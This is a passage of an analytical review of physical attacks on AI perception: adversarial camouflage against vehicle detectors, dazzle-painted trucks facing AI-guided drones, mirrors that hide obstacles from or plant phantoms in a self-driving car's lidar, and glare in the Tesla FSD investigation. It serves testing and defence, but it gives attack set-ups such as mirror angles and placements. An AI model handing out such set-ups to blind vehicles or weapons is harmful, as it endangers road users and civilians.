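5. They print the result, stick it on a real object and photograph it.

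The fourth step minimises an average score, as for a patch, and a low average can hide a few views from which the vehicle is still obvious. Lou and colleagues therefore keep a difficulty score $s_i$ for each combination $i$ of camera angle, distance and lighting, update it with the detector's latest confidence in the vehicle, $f_i$, and choose the next combination with probability $P(i)$:

$$s_i \leftarrow 0.5\,s_i + 0.5\,f_i, \qquad P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

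With only two views, scored 0.9 and 0.1, the software would pick the harder one 69% of the time. Without this step, the average precision of six detectors was 9.7 on the 0 to 100 scale, compared with 6.8 for the full method. Leaving out the separation of paint and light raised it to 12.6.

### Results from 2026

Two other papers from 2026 tackle different weaknesses of computed camouflage. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, want one paint scheme to fool many detectors, including ones the attacker has never tried. Optimising against several models at once can fail because they pull the paint in opposite directions. If one model's score falls when a spot gets lighter and another's falls when it gets darker, the average change is close to zero. The team compares the directions $g_a$ and $g_b$ in which two models would change the paint,

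$$S = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|},$$

and uses the result to pick four dissimilar models. It then divides the paint into small squares and realigns the conflicting changes within each square before combining them.

In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs. The new surface imitates either the vehicle's immediate surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as trees. They also train the generator to lower the detector's score. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work.

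| Method | Simulated or edited images | Physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | Average precision of YOLOv3 fell from 52.5 to 2.3 | Toy car at 1:24 scale: from 91.3 to 28.4 on YOLOv3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Success in 76.8% to 82.1% of images, by type of detector | Model car at 1:18 scale: 65.7% to 72.8% of images |
| Fang and colleagues | Average precision of Faster R-CNN on aerial photographs fell from 98.3 to 18.3 (surroundings) or 27.5 (scene) | Patterns projected on 3D-printed models: confidence fell clearly |

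Lou and colleagues took about 1,200 photographs of the toy car for each method they compared, under strong, normal and low light. They used YOLOv3 both to design the paint and to test it on the toy car, so the physical result describes a white-box attack. In simulation, the same paint was much less effective against DINO and GLIP, which are more robust models. It lowered average precision from 89.9 to 74.2 on DINO and from 93.9 to 67.5 on GLIP.

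The paper also overstates its lead in the physical comparison. It claims 6.1 points over the best rival method, but its own table includes a stronger rival, which cuts the lead to 4.4 points. One of the older schemes left the toy car at 83.3, so covering a car with a strange computed pattern isn't enough by itself. A scrambled copy of the best pattern would have been a better control.

Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%. Their method did slightly better on unseen detectors than on the four used to compute the attack, perhaps because the team had deliberately included some difficult models. The choice of models mattered more than their number. Two closely related detectors worked poorly together, and adding a fifth model to the four improved almost nothing. A black-box test with a single substitute model can therefore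 badly underestimate what an attacker could do.

Fang and colleagues' results help separate the effect of blending in from that of optimising against the detector. When they repainted vehicles in aerial photographs to match the surroundings, without trying to lower the detector's score, Faster R-CNN's average precision fell only from 98.3 to 92.4. Optimising against the detector lowered it to 18.3. But with ViTDet and the scene-based style, blending in alone lowered average precision from 97.8 to 52.9, and optimisation then lowered it to 11.1. Testers who compared optimised camouflage only with a car in its original paint would attribute both effects to the optimisation.

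The edited images also transferred well between detectors. Patterns computed on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLOv8's average precision on the aerial photographs from 95.4 to 19.3. However, the generator designs a new pattern for each photograph, so these figures don't show how well a single painted pattern would work from different angles. The study of human observers is also limited, because participants chose which method's result best matched a reference area, and the study didn't measure whether they would overlook the vehicle.

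An older study, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), shows that a pattern may need to cover only a small part of an object. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues pasted patches on aircraft in satellite and aerial images and ran YOLOv2 on them. They rotated the patches through all angles during optimisation because aircraft on the ground can point in any direction.

| Patch | Share of the aircraft's box | Average precision with random noise | With the computed patch |
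|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The small patch's effect is more striking because random noise of the same size had almost no effect. A less colourful version of the patch was much less effective. Adhikari and colleagues didn't test a printed patch on a real aircraft, and YOLOv2 was already an old detector in 2020.

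### What toy cars and simulators leave untested

At 1:24 scale, photographing the toy from 20 to 50 cm away is equivalent to photographing a real car from 4.8 to 12 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 12 metres in less than half a second. The toy-car test is therefore relevant mainly to the very end of an attack and is weak evidence about the search, when a truck may be a few dozen pixels long. In Fang and colleagues' aerial photographs, one pixel covers 12.5 cm of ground, so a 4.5-metre car is 36 pixels long and paint details smaller than 12.5 cm are lost.

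Haze is missing at this scale as well. By the usual formula for visibility, contrast falls with distance $d$ as

$$C = C_0\, e^{-3.9\,d/V},$$

where $V$ is the distance at which a black object fades into the horizon. With $V$ at 5 km, a truck 1 km away has lost more than half its contrast. Mud, worn paint, open doors and cargo are missing too, as are the drone's own vibration and video compression. Most of the detectors in these studies came from general collections of photographs, whereas a military detector may have learned from the sensor and vehicles it will meet.

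Testing an attack in the same simulator used to optimise it also biases the result, because the test repeats the simulator's mistakes. Liu and colleagues lost about ten percentage points when they moved from simulation to the model car, which they attribute to differences between the simulated and real scenes. The further loss in moving to a full-sized truck on a road could be larger or smaller.

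A useful intermediate test is to fix printed panels to a real vehicle and fly the actual drone camera past it at several heights and ranges. The team should record the distance at which the detector first finds the vehicle, because a pattern that cuts this distance from 800 to 300 metres may protect a truck even if it fails at 10 metres.

### Marines, tyres and striped trucks

The best-known field case appears in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who heard it from an official at DARPA, the US military research agency. Engineers spent six days training a robot's detector on Marines who walked around it. They then parked the robot in a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded without using paint. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two giggled as they approached under a cardboard box, and one walked behind the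 branches of a fir tree.

The Marines succeeded by moving and looking unlike the people in the training data, without optimising anything. If the eight approaches count as independent encounters, the failure rate against such tricks was at least 69% with 95% confidence. The exercise is also a good model for an inexpensive test, because people who know nothing about neural networks can find weaknesses that engineers didn't think to test for.

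Russian crews began laying old tyres on the wings and bodies of parked bombers in around August 2023 (Newdick, 2026, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*). A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows them on a Tu-95MS at Engels-2 air base. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave tyres on wings as an example of what makes planes hard for many vision models to recognise. Newdick treats this as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. Moore's remark is good evidence that such models have this weakness, but Moore gave no failure rate and no case of a missile that missed.

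Russian trucks painted in zebra stripes appeared in late May 2026. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) reproduces a post of 29 May that shows one, a KamAZ. By 1 June Newdick had found two patterns on KamAZ and Ural trucks, one with fairly straight bands and one with leaf-like swirls. Both patterns extended to the wheels. Accounts from both sides link the paint to the Hornet, a US-made attack drone with AI-assisted guidance that Ukraine uses against supply routes far behind the front. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. In July an Economist article, which Infobae carried in Spanish, added that some Russian drones also had dazzle paint, presumably against Ukrainian interceptors.

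### Does the paint work?

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the striped paint makes trucks look unlike a detector's training data and may work better than many people realise. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy also expects it to have an effect if the training images don't include such patterns. RFE/RL adds that forest green paint and the "Z" markings on Russian vehicles would be obvious cues for a detector to learn. Painting on stripes is cheap and may remove some of those cues.

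Any benefit from the paint depends on what the detector does in the attack. According to RFE/RL, software may flag an object, the operator selects it, and the drone then flies to it by itself. Paint could stop the software from flagging the truck, so that the operator never looks at it, or make the drone lose its lock while flying towards it. Newdick thinks the paint is more likely meant to work in the search phase.

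The main objection is that zebra stripes stand out against a field, which makes the truck easier for people to see. Most combat drones still have a human pilot, as Infobae notes. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, expects the paint to have little effect once a truck is in an operator's sights. The paint could even make matters worse, since the first person to spot the stripes would also know that the truck is military.

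Thermal cameras are another problem for the painters. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told Modern Ghana that dazzle offers very little protection if a drone relies mainly on heat. Fast Company goes further and calls a striped truck thermally identical to any other. That is probably wrong in sunshine, because dark paint absorbs more heat. Suppose dark green absorbs 90% of the sunlight and white 30%, the sun delivers 800 watts per square metre, and the surface loses 20 watts per square metre for each degree above the air. The green areas then end up about

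$$\frac{(0.9-0.3)\times 800}{20} = 24\,^\circ\mathrm{C}$$

warmer than the white ones, and a thermal camera would record stripes as well. At night they would largely vanish. Whether warm and cold stripes confuse a thermal detector is a separate question, and a tester should fly both by day and by night to answer it. A drone that combines visible and thermal images would need its own test.

No one seems to have published a measurement of the paint's effect. The reports of June 2026 don't establish whether it works, and even one of the Russian bloggers who publicised the trucks doubted that it would affect modern drones. Pictures of destroyed striped trucks wouldn't be enough to tell, since plain trucks get destroyed too. A fair comparison needs the number of trips by painted and unpainted trucks on the same roads, the share that drones attacked, and whether a person or a detector found each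 attacked truck. These data are split between the two sides, since Russia has the trip counts and Ukraine knows how its drones' targets were found.

### Repainting and retraining

Most of the experts expect any advantage to be temporary. Humphreys describes a cycle in which the drone's developers retrain the detector on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, the other side changes the pattern, and the developers retrain again. He doesn't estimate how long each cycle takes, so the times below are illustrative guesses.

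| Step | What the side has to collect | Possible time |
|---|---|---|
| Russia paints its trucks | Paint, and no data at all | Hours per truck |
| Ukraine notices the pattern | Footage in which the detector missed a truck, or photographs online | Days |
| Ukraine gathers training images | Thousands of labelled images, from flights or from 3D models | Days if rendered, weeks from combat footage |
| Ukraine retrains, tests and updates its drones | New military images, ordinary traffic and access to the drones | Days to weeks |
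| Russia finds out that the paint has stopped working | Loss records, or a captured drone | Months from records, days with the drone |

"Thousands of images" may be easier to collect than it sounds, but also less useful. Suppose one in ten of the 130 vehicles struck in May had stripes, and each drone recorded ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second. The resulting 3,900 frames would show only 13 trucks, in the light and weather of 13 attacks. Developers can fill the gaps with rendered trucks, using the same 3D tools as the people who compute adversarial camouflage. Newdick notes that digital training can be fast, though it's unclear how hard it would be to handle an unlimited supply of patterns.

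Russia can repaint trucks quickly but has trouble learning which patterns work. If drones hit 2% of plain trucks per trip and the paint halves that, Russia needs records of about 2,300 trips by painted trucks and as many by plain ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Roads, weather and Ukrainian tactics would all change while it collected them. A captured drone would make the search much shorter if its model could be extracted. Adhikari and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one consumer graphics card to compute each of their patches, so computing a new pattern need not be the slow part.

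Ukraine's developers get faster feedback because their drones send back video. According to Infobae, a spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, acknowledged that the Russians were adapting but claimed that Ukraine was adapting faster. He has an interest in making that claim and gave no figures.

The length of the cycle depends largely on whether retraining on one pattern helps with the next. A tester can measure this by retraining the detector on zebra stripes and testing it on the leaf-like pattern, which it hasn't seen. If it detects both, another repaint gains little. If it detects only the stripes, the retraining helps only until the next pattern appears, and the developers should train on many random patterns before then.

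### Civilian vehicles and human approval

Retraining can also make a detector more dangerous to civilians. Marijan warns that a system trained too heavily on one pattern may flag things that look similar, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a print on a building. De Cubber similarly says that training on military buses shouldn't lead a detector to flag school buses. Newdick suggests that drones could search for the stripes, arguing that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But the Hornet attacks trucks on roads that civilian vehicles share, according to RFE/RL, and Vesti.bg notes that British carmakers often disguise test cars in a similar way.

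Even a low false-alarm rate matters when civilian traffic is heavy. Suppose 20 striped military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles use a road in a day. A retrained detector that finds 95% of the trucks and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian vehicles proposes 19 military trucks and 20 civilian vehicles as targets. Its overall accuracy is 98%, but more than half of the targets it proposes are civilian. The opposing side could make this worse by painting stripes on civilian lorries, or civilians might paint their own.

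A human check could catch many of those errors. The Brave1 spokesman told RFE/RL that a person always authorises strikes and that AI may help with parts of the process. Some experts believe that the Hornet is capable of finding and attacking a target without a person, which doesn't contradict him. But he speaks for one side in a war, and there is no public record to check his statement against. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs the US military, so it doesn't determine how Ukraine uses an American-made drone.

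Operator approval also protects only against false detections. An operator can reject a civilian lorry that the software proposes as a target, but can't approve a striped truck that the software never flagged unless they spot it themselves. Whether they reject the lorry depends on how long they have, how sharp the picture is and how many drones they supervise. RFE/RL reports that one person could oversee several Hornets at once. Tests of a retrained detector should therefore include operators working at their normal pace, with striped civilian lorries mixed into the traffic, and should count how many of those lorries the operators approve.

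## Testing with mirrors, glass and glare

Unlike paint and prints, which change an object's surface, a mirror changes the path of the light. Even a sensor that is working perfectly can therefore report a person where nobody is standing, or an empty road where there is an object.

### How a mirror creates a phantom and hides an obstacle

A flat mirror shows a virtual image of each object, as far behind the glass as the object stands in front of it. If $m_0$ is a point on the mirror and $\hat n$ a vector of length 1 at right angles to its surface, an object at $q$ appears at

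$$q' = q - 2\big((q - m_0)\cdot \hat n\big)\,\hat n.$$

A detector that draws a box around a person's reflection in a mirror has correctly recognised a person, but nobody is standing where the image appears. The error can't be detected from the person's apparent size. If light travels 6 metres from the person to the mirror and 10 metres from there to the camera, the person looks as tall as someone standing 16 metres away.

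A lidar also places reflected objects behind the mirror, because it calculates their position as if each pulse travelled in a straight line. It finds the distance by multiplying the time until a pulse returns by the speed of light and halving the result. A pulse that goes 10 metres to a mirror, 6 metres on to a person and back the same way has covered 32 metres. The lidar therefore records a point 16 metres away in the direction the pulse left, 6 metres behind the mirror. The mirror itself may return nothing, because smooth glass scatters very little light back.

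A real obstacle behind a mirror disappears because no pulse reaches it, and the lidar records whatever the mirror reflects instead. If the mirror reflects the sky, there is no return. A reflection of the road is more deceptive. An upright mirror changes the horizontal position of what it reflects but not the height, so a patch of road in front of the mirror appears behind it, still at road level. If a lidar is mounted 2.2 metres above the road and an upright mirror stands 4 metres away, a pulse that hits the mirror 0.2 metres above the road has dropped 2 metres on the way. It drops the last 0.2 metres while travelling 0.4 metres back towards the car, so the lidar records flat road 0.4 metres behind the mirror, perhaps just where a traffic cone stands.

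A phantom always lies on a straight line from the sensor through the mirror, so a roadside mirror can't put one directly ahead of a car on a straight road. It can put one in the car's planned path at a bend or junction, where the path crosses that line.

Reflections also complicate predictions of where pedestrians will go, because a window parallel to the road reverses movement towards or away from the road. When someone crosses the pavement towards a shop door, their reflection appears to walk from inside the shop towards the road.

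### Mirrors against a self-driving car

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both effects on a car with a 128-channel roof lidar that scanned ten times a second. They used ordinary glass mirrors, which cost about $60 in total, in a closed car park in dry, mostly clear weather.

To hide an obstacle, the researchers put a 60 by 40 cm mirror in front of a half-metre traffic cone, 4 metres from the stationary car. They tried four mirror angles from 0 to 45 degrees, with two ten-second runs at each. The cone vanished in all eight runs. The car's open-source driving software, Autoware, marked the place as free to drive through, although a cone and a mirror stood there. The result is clear, but it covers one cone at one distance, and the roughly 100 scans in each run repeat almost the same measurement.

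To create a phantom, the team mounted two, four or six mirror tiles on a white board at the edge of a junction and approached it from about 20 metres away at 8 km/h. The mirrors reflected the car's own bodywork, and phantom points appeared in every trial. Their number grew faster than the mirror area $A$, in proportion to about $A^{1.25}$ in the team's fitted formula. Autoware reported an unknown object with two tiles, a car with 65% confidence with four, and a car with 74% confidence with six.

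The team then let the car drive itself towards the six tiles. The angle of the mirrors determined when it stopped. At 30 degrees the phantom appeared only within the last few metres, and the car stopped abruptly. At 45 degrees it stopped partway through the turn, and at 60 degrees it stopped before the turn began. The paper describes the successful attacks in detail but gives no success rate per encounter.

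*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same mirror recordings, suggests that the detector's high confidence was unusual. The detector labelled the phantom a car in only 13 of 216 scans. Testing only the labels would have greatly understated the attack's effect, because Autoware's planner brakes for any obstacle in its path, whatever the label. In the recordings with the largest mirror, phantom points formed an obstacle in the car's path in 41 of 85 scans.

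### A defence that removes reflected points

The MirrorGuard program filters the lidar's points before any other software uses them. It relies on three consequences of reflection: the line from the lidar to a phantom has to pass through the mirror, a solid mirror blocks any direct view of what lies behind it, and a reflected object usually appears dark in the lidar data because the pulse loses light at the mirror twice.

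For each scan, the program first removes the road surface and groups the remaining points. It looks for flat, nearly upright surfaces 2 to 18 metres away, then for groups of points that appear behind them. For a point $p$, the line from the lidar crosses the mirror's plane after the fraction

$$\lambda = \frac{m_0\cdot\hat n}{p\cdot\hat n}$$

of the distance to $p$. In the example above, $\lambda$ is 10/16, or 0.625. A value between 0 and 1 means that the surface lies in front of the point, and the program checks that the crossing falls inside the surface's edges. It then compares the group's brightness with that of other objects at a similar range, and usually waits for about four scans before it removes the points.

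On nine real recordings with three mirror sizes and three angles, the filter removed 96.3% of the points that made up the phantom car. Of all the points it removed, 98.3% were reflections. It wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other points. In simulated drives without the filter, the car stopped for the phantom in all 20 runs. In five further runs with another car behind, that car ran into it each time. With the filter, there were no stops or collisions. A mirror board with its reflection switched off also caused no stops, which shows that the reflection, not the board, was responsible. Zero stops in 20 drives is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. The drives also covered only two mirror angles, and the ten at each angle differed only in when the software started.

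The evidence on false alarms is limited, despite the 22.9 million points. Apart from the mirror recordings, the real-world check used two city drives with 459 scans in total, or about 46 seconds of traffic at ten scans a second. The filter removed nothing at object height from the car's path, but a fleet would need the same result over thousands of hours.

Bouferroum and colleagues also tested against attackers who know the whole design. The most promising attack is to make the phantom brighter, since the recorded phantoms were only about 0.14 to 0.17 times as bright as their background. Reflecting a white car didn't help, because its phantom was just as dark to the lidar. A road sign or a reflective safety vest would be a natural choice for an attacker, as both return laser pulses strongly. When the team artificially doubled the phantoms' brightness, the filter still removed 89% of the points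 in the real recordings and prevented every stop in ten simulated drives. For much brighter phantoms, they propose leaving out the darkness check, which removes about 89% of the points at any brightness they tried.

Some weaknesses remain:

- The filter doesn't address hidden obstacles, which are the more dangerous half of the 2025 attack.
- It assumes a single flat mirror that doesn't move, so curved or moving mirrors and reflections between two mirrors are open questions.
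- At 35 km/h it missed the phantom in one of five simulated drives at each of two mirror angles, because the phantom was visible in only three scans.
- Nobody has tested it in rain or fog, or on a moving car that depends on it.

It can also delay or remove points that come from real pedestrians. The program holds back points in the direction of a suspected mirror until it has decided whether to keep them, so they reach the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan instead of 0.13. At 50 km/h, a car travels 8 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. The bright, flat side of a van can resemble a mirror, and a child may step out from behind it. When the team placed a pedestrian next to a phantom, the filter removed up to 7.2% of the pedestrian's points. That loss is probably tolerable at close range but matters more for someone far away, because the scan records few points from them.

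### Glass, shop windows and wet roads

Glass is harder to recognise than a mirror because it both reflects and transmits light. A clean pane reflects about 8% of the light that meets it head-on, counting both faces, and transmits about 92%. A lidar pulse that passes through the pane twice keeps about 85% of its strength, so the lidar records the furniture inside a shop almost as if there were no window. A pulse that reflects from the pane twice keeps less than 1%. But at 80 degrees from head-on, the pane reflects about half the light, and a pulse that reflects twice keeps roughly 30%. A robot driving straight at a glass door may therefore fail to detect it, while a car driving along a row of shop windows may record a false second street behind them.

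A camera records the sum of the two scenes. With $L_{\text{in}}$ for the brightness behind the pane and $L_{\text{out}}$ for the brightness in front, each pixel receives

$$I = 0.92\,L_{\text{in}} + 0.08\,L_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose a shop window reflects 8% of the light and transmits 92%. If the sunlit street has a brightness of 5,000 and the shop 50, the reflection contributes 400 to the image and the shop 46, so the image mostly shows the street. After dark, the street may have a brightness of 5 and the lit shop 500, so the image shows the customers inside. The same window can therefore cause different errors by day and by night. Apart from frames, dirt and stickers, glass has no colour or texture of its own for a network to learn.

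Computer vision researchers began to treat this as a segmentation problem, in which a network marks every pixel that belongs to a mirror or pane. *Where Is My Mirror?* (Yang et al., 2019) introduced about 4,000 photographs of mirrors with hand-drawn outlines, and a network that detected mirrors by abrupt changes of content at their edges. *Don't Hit Me! Glass Detection in Real-World Scenes* (Mei et al., 2020) introduced a collection of similar size for glass. Its network used a wide area around each pixel, because a small piece of window looks the same as whatever is behind it. Both collections consist of separate photographs, so a good score on them doesn't establish how early a moving car would recognise a window.

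In the more recent MirrorGuard experiments, Bouferroum and colleagues trained five published machine-learning methods, four of them neural networks, to mark reflected lidar points, leaving out one recording at a time for testing. The best network found 98.4% of the reflected points, slightly more than MirrorGuard, but only 50% when tested on mirror angles outside its training range. When trained in simulation, all five methods did well on new simulated drives, but on real recordings at least 97% of the points they removed were not reflections. A tester should therefore be suspicious of any result in which the training and test images share the same mirrors, angles or street.

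There is little measured evidence for shop windows and wet roads. In one of the city drives, the car passed a row of shop fronts and MirrorGuard removed nothing from the car's path, but the team says a dedicated test of glazed buildings and wet roads still needs to be done.

Optics give a reason to test on wet roads. For a camera 1.4 metres above a smooth film of water, the surface 30 metres ahead reflects about three quarters of the light. Real asphalt is rougher, so it reflects less cleanly. A pedestrian's reflection, if clear, appears upside down below their feet, and a detector might include it in the box it draws around them. Software that estimates distance from the bottom edge of the box would then place a person who is 30 metres away at about 13 metres. Water also reflects most of a lidar pulse forwards, away from the sensor, so the road surface can disappear from the scan.

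### Glare as lost information

Glare can hide a pedestrian from a camera, and the camera's software can correct only part of the effect. When glare saturates pixels, meaning they reach their maximum value, no later processing can separate a bright coat from the brighter sky behind it.

The second is flare, which is stray light that scatters inside the lens or on a dirty windscreen and spreads over the picture. If it adds the same amount $V$ everywhere, the contrast $C$ between a pedestrian and a background of brightness $L_b$ falls to

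$$C' = C\,\frac{L_b}{L_b + V}.$$

A pedestrian with a brightness of 20 against a background of 40 has a contrast of 50%. Flare that adds 360 to both values raises them to 380 and 400, which reduces the contrast to 5%. The difference is still 20, but the camera may round it away when it converts the picture to a small range of values.

An object can also have low contrast without any stray light, when it is about as bright as what lies behind it. Tesla gave this explanation for the best-known early crash of a car with automated steering.

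On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S using its Autopilot system. The car drove under the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h), killing its driver. In *A Tragic Loss* (2016), Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, added that the radar ignored anything that looked like an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking.

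In 2017, however, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car's systems had not been designed to recognise a lorry crossing its path. It blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and on the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It also criticised Tesla's design for letting drivers disengage from driving for long periods. NHTSA had closed its investigation earlier that year without finding a defect. It estimated that the trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds.

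The two accounts are compatible but call for different tests. If the white paint was the cause, a dark trailer should have triggered the brakes, whereas colour made no difference if the system couldn't respond to crossing vehicles. Glare into the lens is an unlikely cause, since the car was heading east in the late afternoon with the sun behind it. Nobody can tell from the crash alone which explanation is right, but a tester can separate them with four conditions: a white and a dark trailer, each crossing the road and each standing in line with the traffic.

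### The investigation of Tesla's camera-only system

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that a person has to supervise, now relies on cameras alone. Tesla developed "degradation detection", software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, on 17 October 2024. It listed four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, all with Tesla's FSD switched on. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, that car was a 2021 Model Y and the others were Model 3s.

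On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the software had not detected common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had not warned the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

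The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report in June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation software the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. It also suspected under-reporting, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD switched on. Nine is therefore a minimum, and a crash rate can't be calculated without knowing the distance driven in glare and fog.

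NHTSA's opening document for the second stage (2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million. The agency is concerned about the updated software as well as the original, and has added six recent incidents for analysis.

Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare. If this means that the network receives the sensor's raw counts instead of a processed picture, the claim is plausible for moderate flare. Suppose one pixel collects 2,000 photons from a pedestrian, another collects 4,000 from the background, and flare adds 36,000 to each. The difference is still 2,000, and its random variation rises from about 77 to 279. This makes the pedestrian harder to separate from the background, but raw counts would preserve the difference. They wouldn't if the pixels had already reached their maximum,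 and they couldn't restore light blocked by fog or dust, which the investigation also covers.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for test results on photon counting and a list of the cars that have it. It also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a system without radar. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks what studies supported this change, since a quieter alert may be easier to overlook. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August.

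As of December 2026, NHTSA doesn't seem to have closed the case or announced a recall over visibility. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, still describes the case as an engineering analysis. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD on 21 November. In its announcement, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims 25 times better handling of safety-critical cases and more natural speeds in bad weather, but doesn't mention glare or visibility warnings.

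### A test procedure

The tests below need a closed track and soft targets, because a car that fails to detect a mirror will drive into it. Each row has a control run in which only the optical effect is missing.

| Hazard | Set-up | What to vary | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom in a mirror | Upright mirror at a junction, reflecting the car or a dummy | Mirror area; angles from 30 to 60 degrees; speed | Same mirror under matt cloth |
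| Obstacle hidden by a mirror | Mirror in front of a foam block | Angles from 0 to 45 degrees; distance | Block without the mirror |
| Shop window | Large pane beside the lane, with a dummy in front of it or behind it | Day and night; viewing angle; direction of walking | Empty frame |
| Bus shelter | Dummy steps out from behind a glass wall | Clean and dirty glass; speed | Empty frame |
| Wet road | Dummy on a wetted lane, with a lamp or low sun ahead | Depth of water; height of the light | Dry lane in the same light |
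| Low sun | Dummy crosses while the car drives towards the sun | Sun at 3, 5, 10 and 20 degrees; clean and dirty windscreen | Same approach with the sun behind cloud |

Tests should include a person behind the glass of a bus shelter, because a filter such as MirrorGuard treats whatever is behind a flat surface as suspect and could reject a real person. Tests with mirrors should include angles that the developers didn't use, because the learned methods performed badly at such angles.

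Test teams need to plan around the sun's height, which determines where its reflection appears on a smooth wet road. The reflection lies $h/\tan\alpha$ ahead of the camera, where $h$ is the camera's height and $\alpha$ is the sun's angle above the horizon. For a camera at 1.4 metres, it is 8 metres ahead when the sun is at 10 degrees and 27 metres ahead at 3 degrees, which is closer to where a car has to detect a pedestrian. At a latitude of 40 degrees in spring or autumn, the low sun rises or sinks by 1 degree in about five minutes. A team that wants to stay within 1 degree of its target therefore has roughly ten minutes for its runs and needs several days to collect enough encounters. A bright lamp can replace the sun between sessions, though the team should check that it produces similar flare in the actual camera.

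For a supervised system, the result that matters most is the warning time. A driver who takes $t_r$ seconds to react and then brakes at a deceleration $a$ from speed $v$ needs a warning at least

$$t_w = t_r + \frac{v}{2a}$$

seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. The table assumes braking at 6 m/s². Bouferroum and colleagues used a reaction time of 1.75 seconds for the following driver in their simulation. The 4 seconds are an illustrative allowance for someone who has been letting the car drive and has to look up first.

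| Speed | Reaction in 1.75 s | Reaction in 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 2.9 s, or 40 m | 5.2 s, or 72 m |
| 100 km/h | 4.1 s, or 113 m | 6.3 s, or 175 m |

These distances mean the software has to react to the poor visibility itself. If it waits until it loses track of a pedestrian or a car ahead, it will often react too late.

The team should log when the glare or fog first comes into view, when the system recognises it, when the alert appears, and when the system brakes or hands over control. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for nearly the same intervals. A separate trial with ordinary drivers should measure how long they take to notice the alert, with and without a chime. The team also has to drive in good visibility and count needless warnings per hour, because drivers learn to ignore an alert that appears on every sunny evening.

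## Testing with pictures, projections and optical illusions

A detector may draw the same kind of box around a mirror reflection, which shows a real person in the wrong place, and a poster or projection of a person who isn't there.

The word "illusion" covers three things. A flat picture can pass for a solid object, as when a detector mistakes a projected figure or a picture on the side of a bus for a real pedestrian. Light can change how a real surface looks, so software may fail to recognise a stop sign with a pattern projected on it. And some drawings mislead human vision, for example by making two equal lines look unequal. The first two directly affect driving, while the drawings have so far mostly helped researchers study how networks represent images.

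### What a single camera can't measure

A camera records the direction light comes from, but not how far it has travelled. A point $X$ metres to the side of the camera's axis, $Y$ metres above it and $Z$ metres away lands in the image at

$$u = \frac{fX}{Z}, \qquad v = \frac{fY}{Z},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Doubling $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ changes neither $u$ nor $v$, so a scene and a copy twice as large and twice as far away give the same image. Each point can also slide along its own line of sight without moving in the image. A flat painting can therefore match a deep scene exactly, as long as the camera stays at one viewpoint.

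In July 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video in which his car's display kept showing a yellow traffic light where a low, yellow moon hung over the road. The moon spans about half a degree of the sky, the same angle as a 30 cm traffic-light lens seen from 33 metres away, so the two can appear the same size, shape and colour in a single frame.

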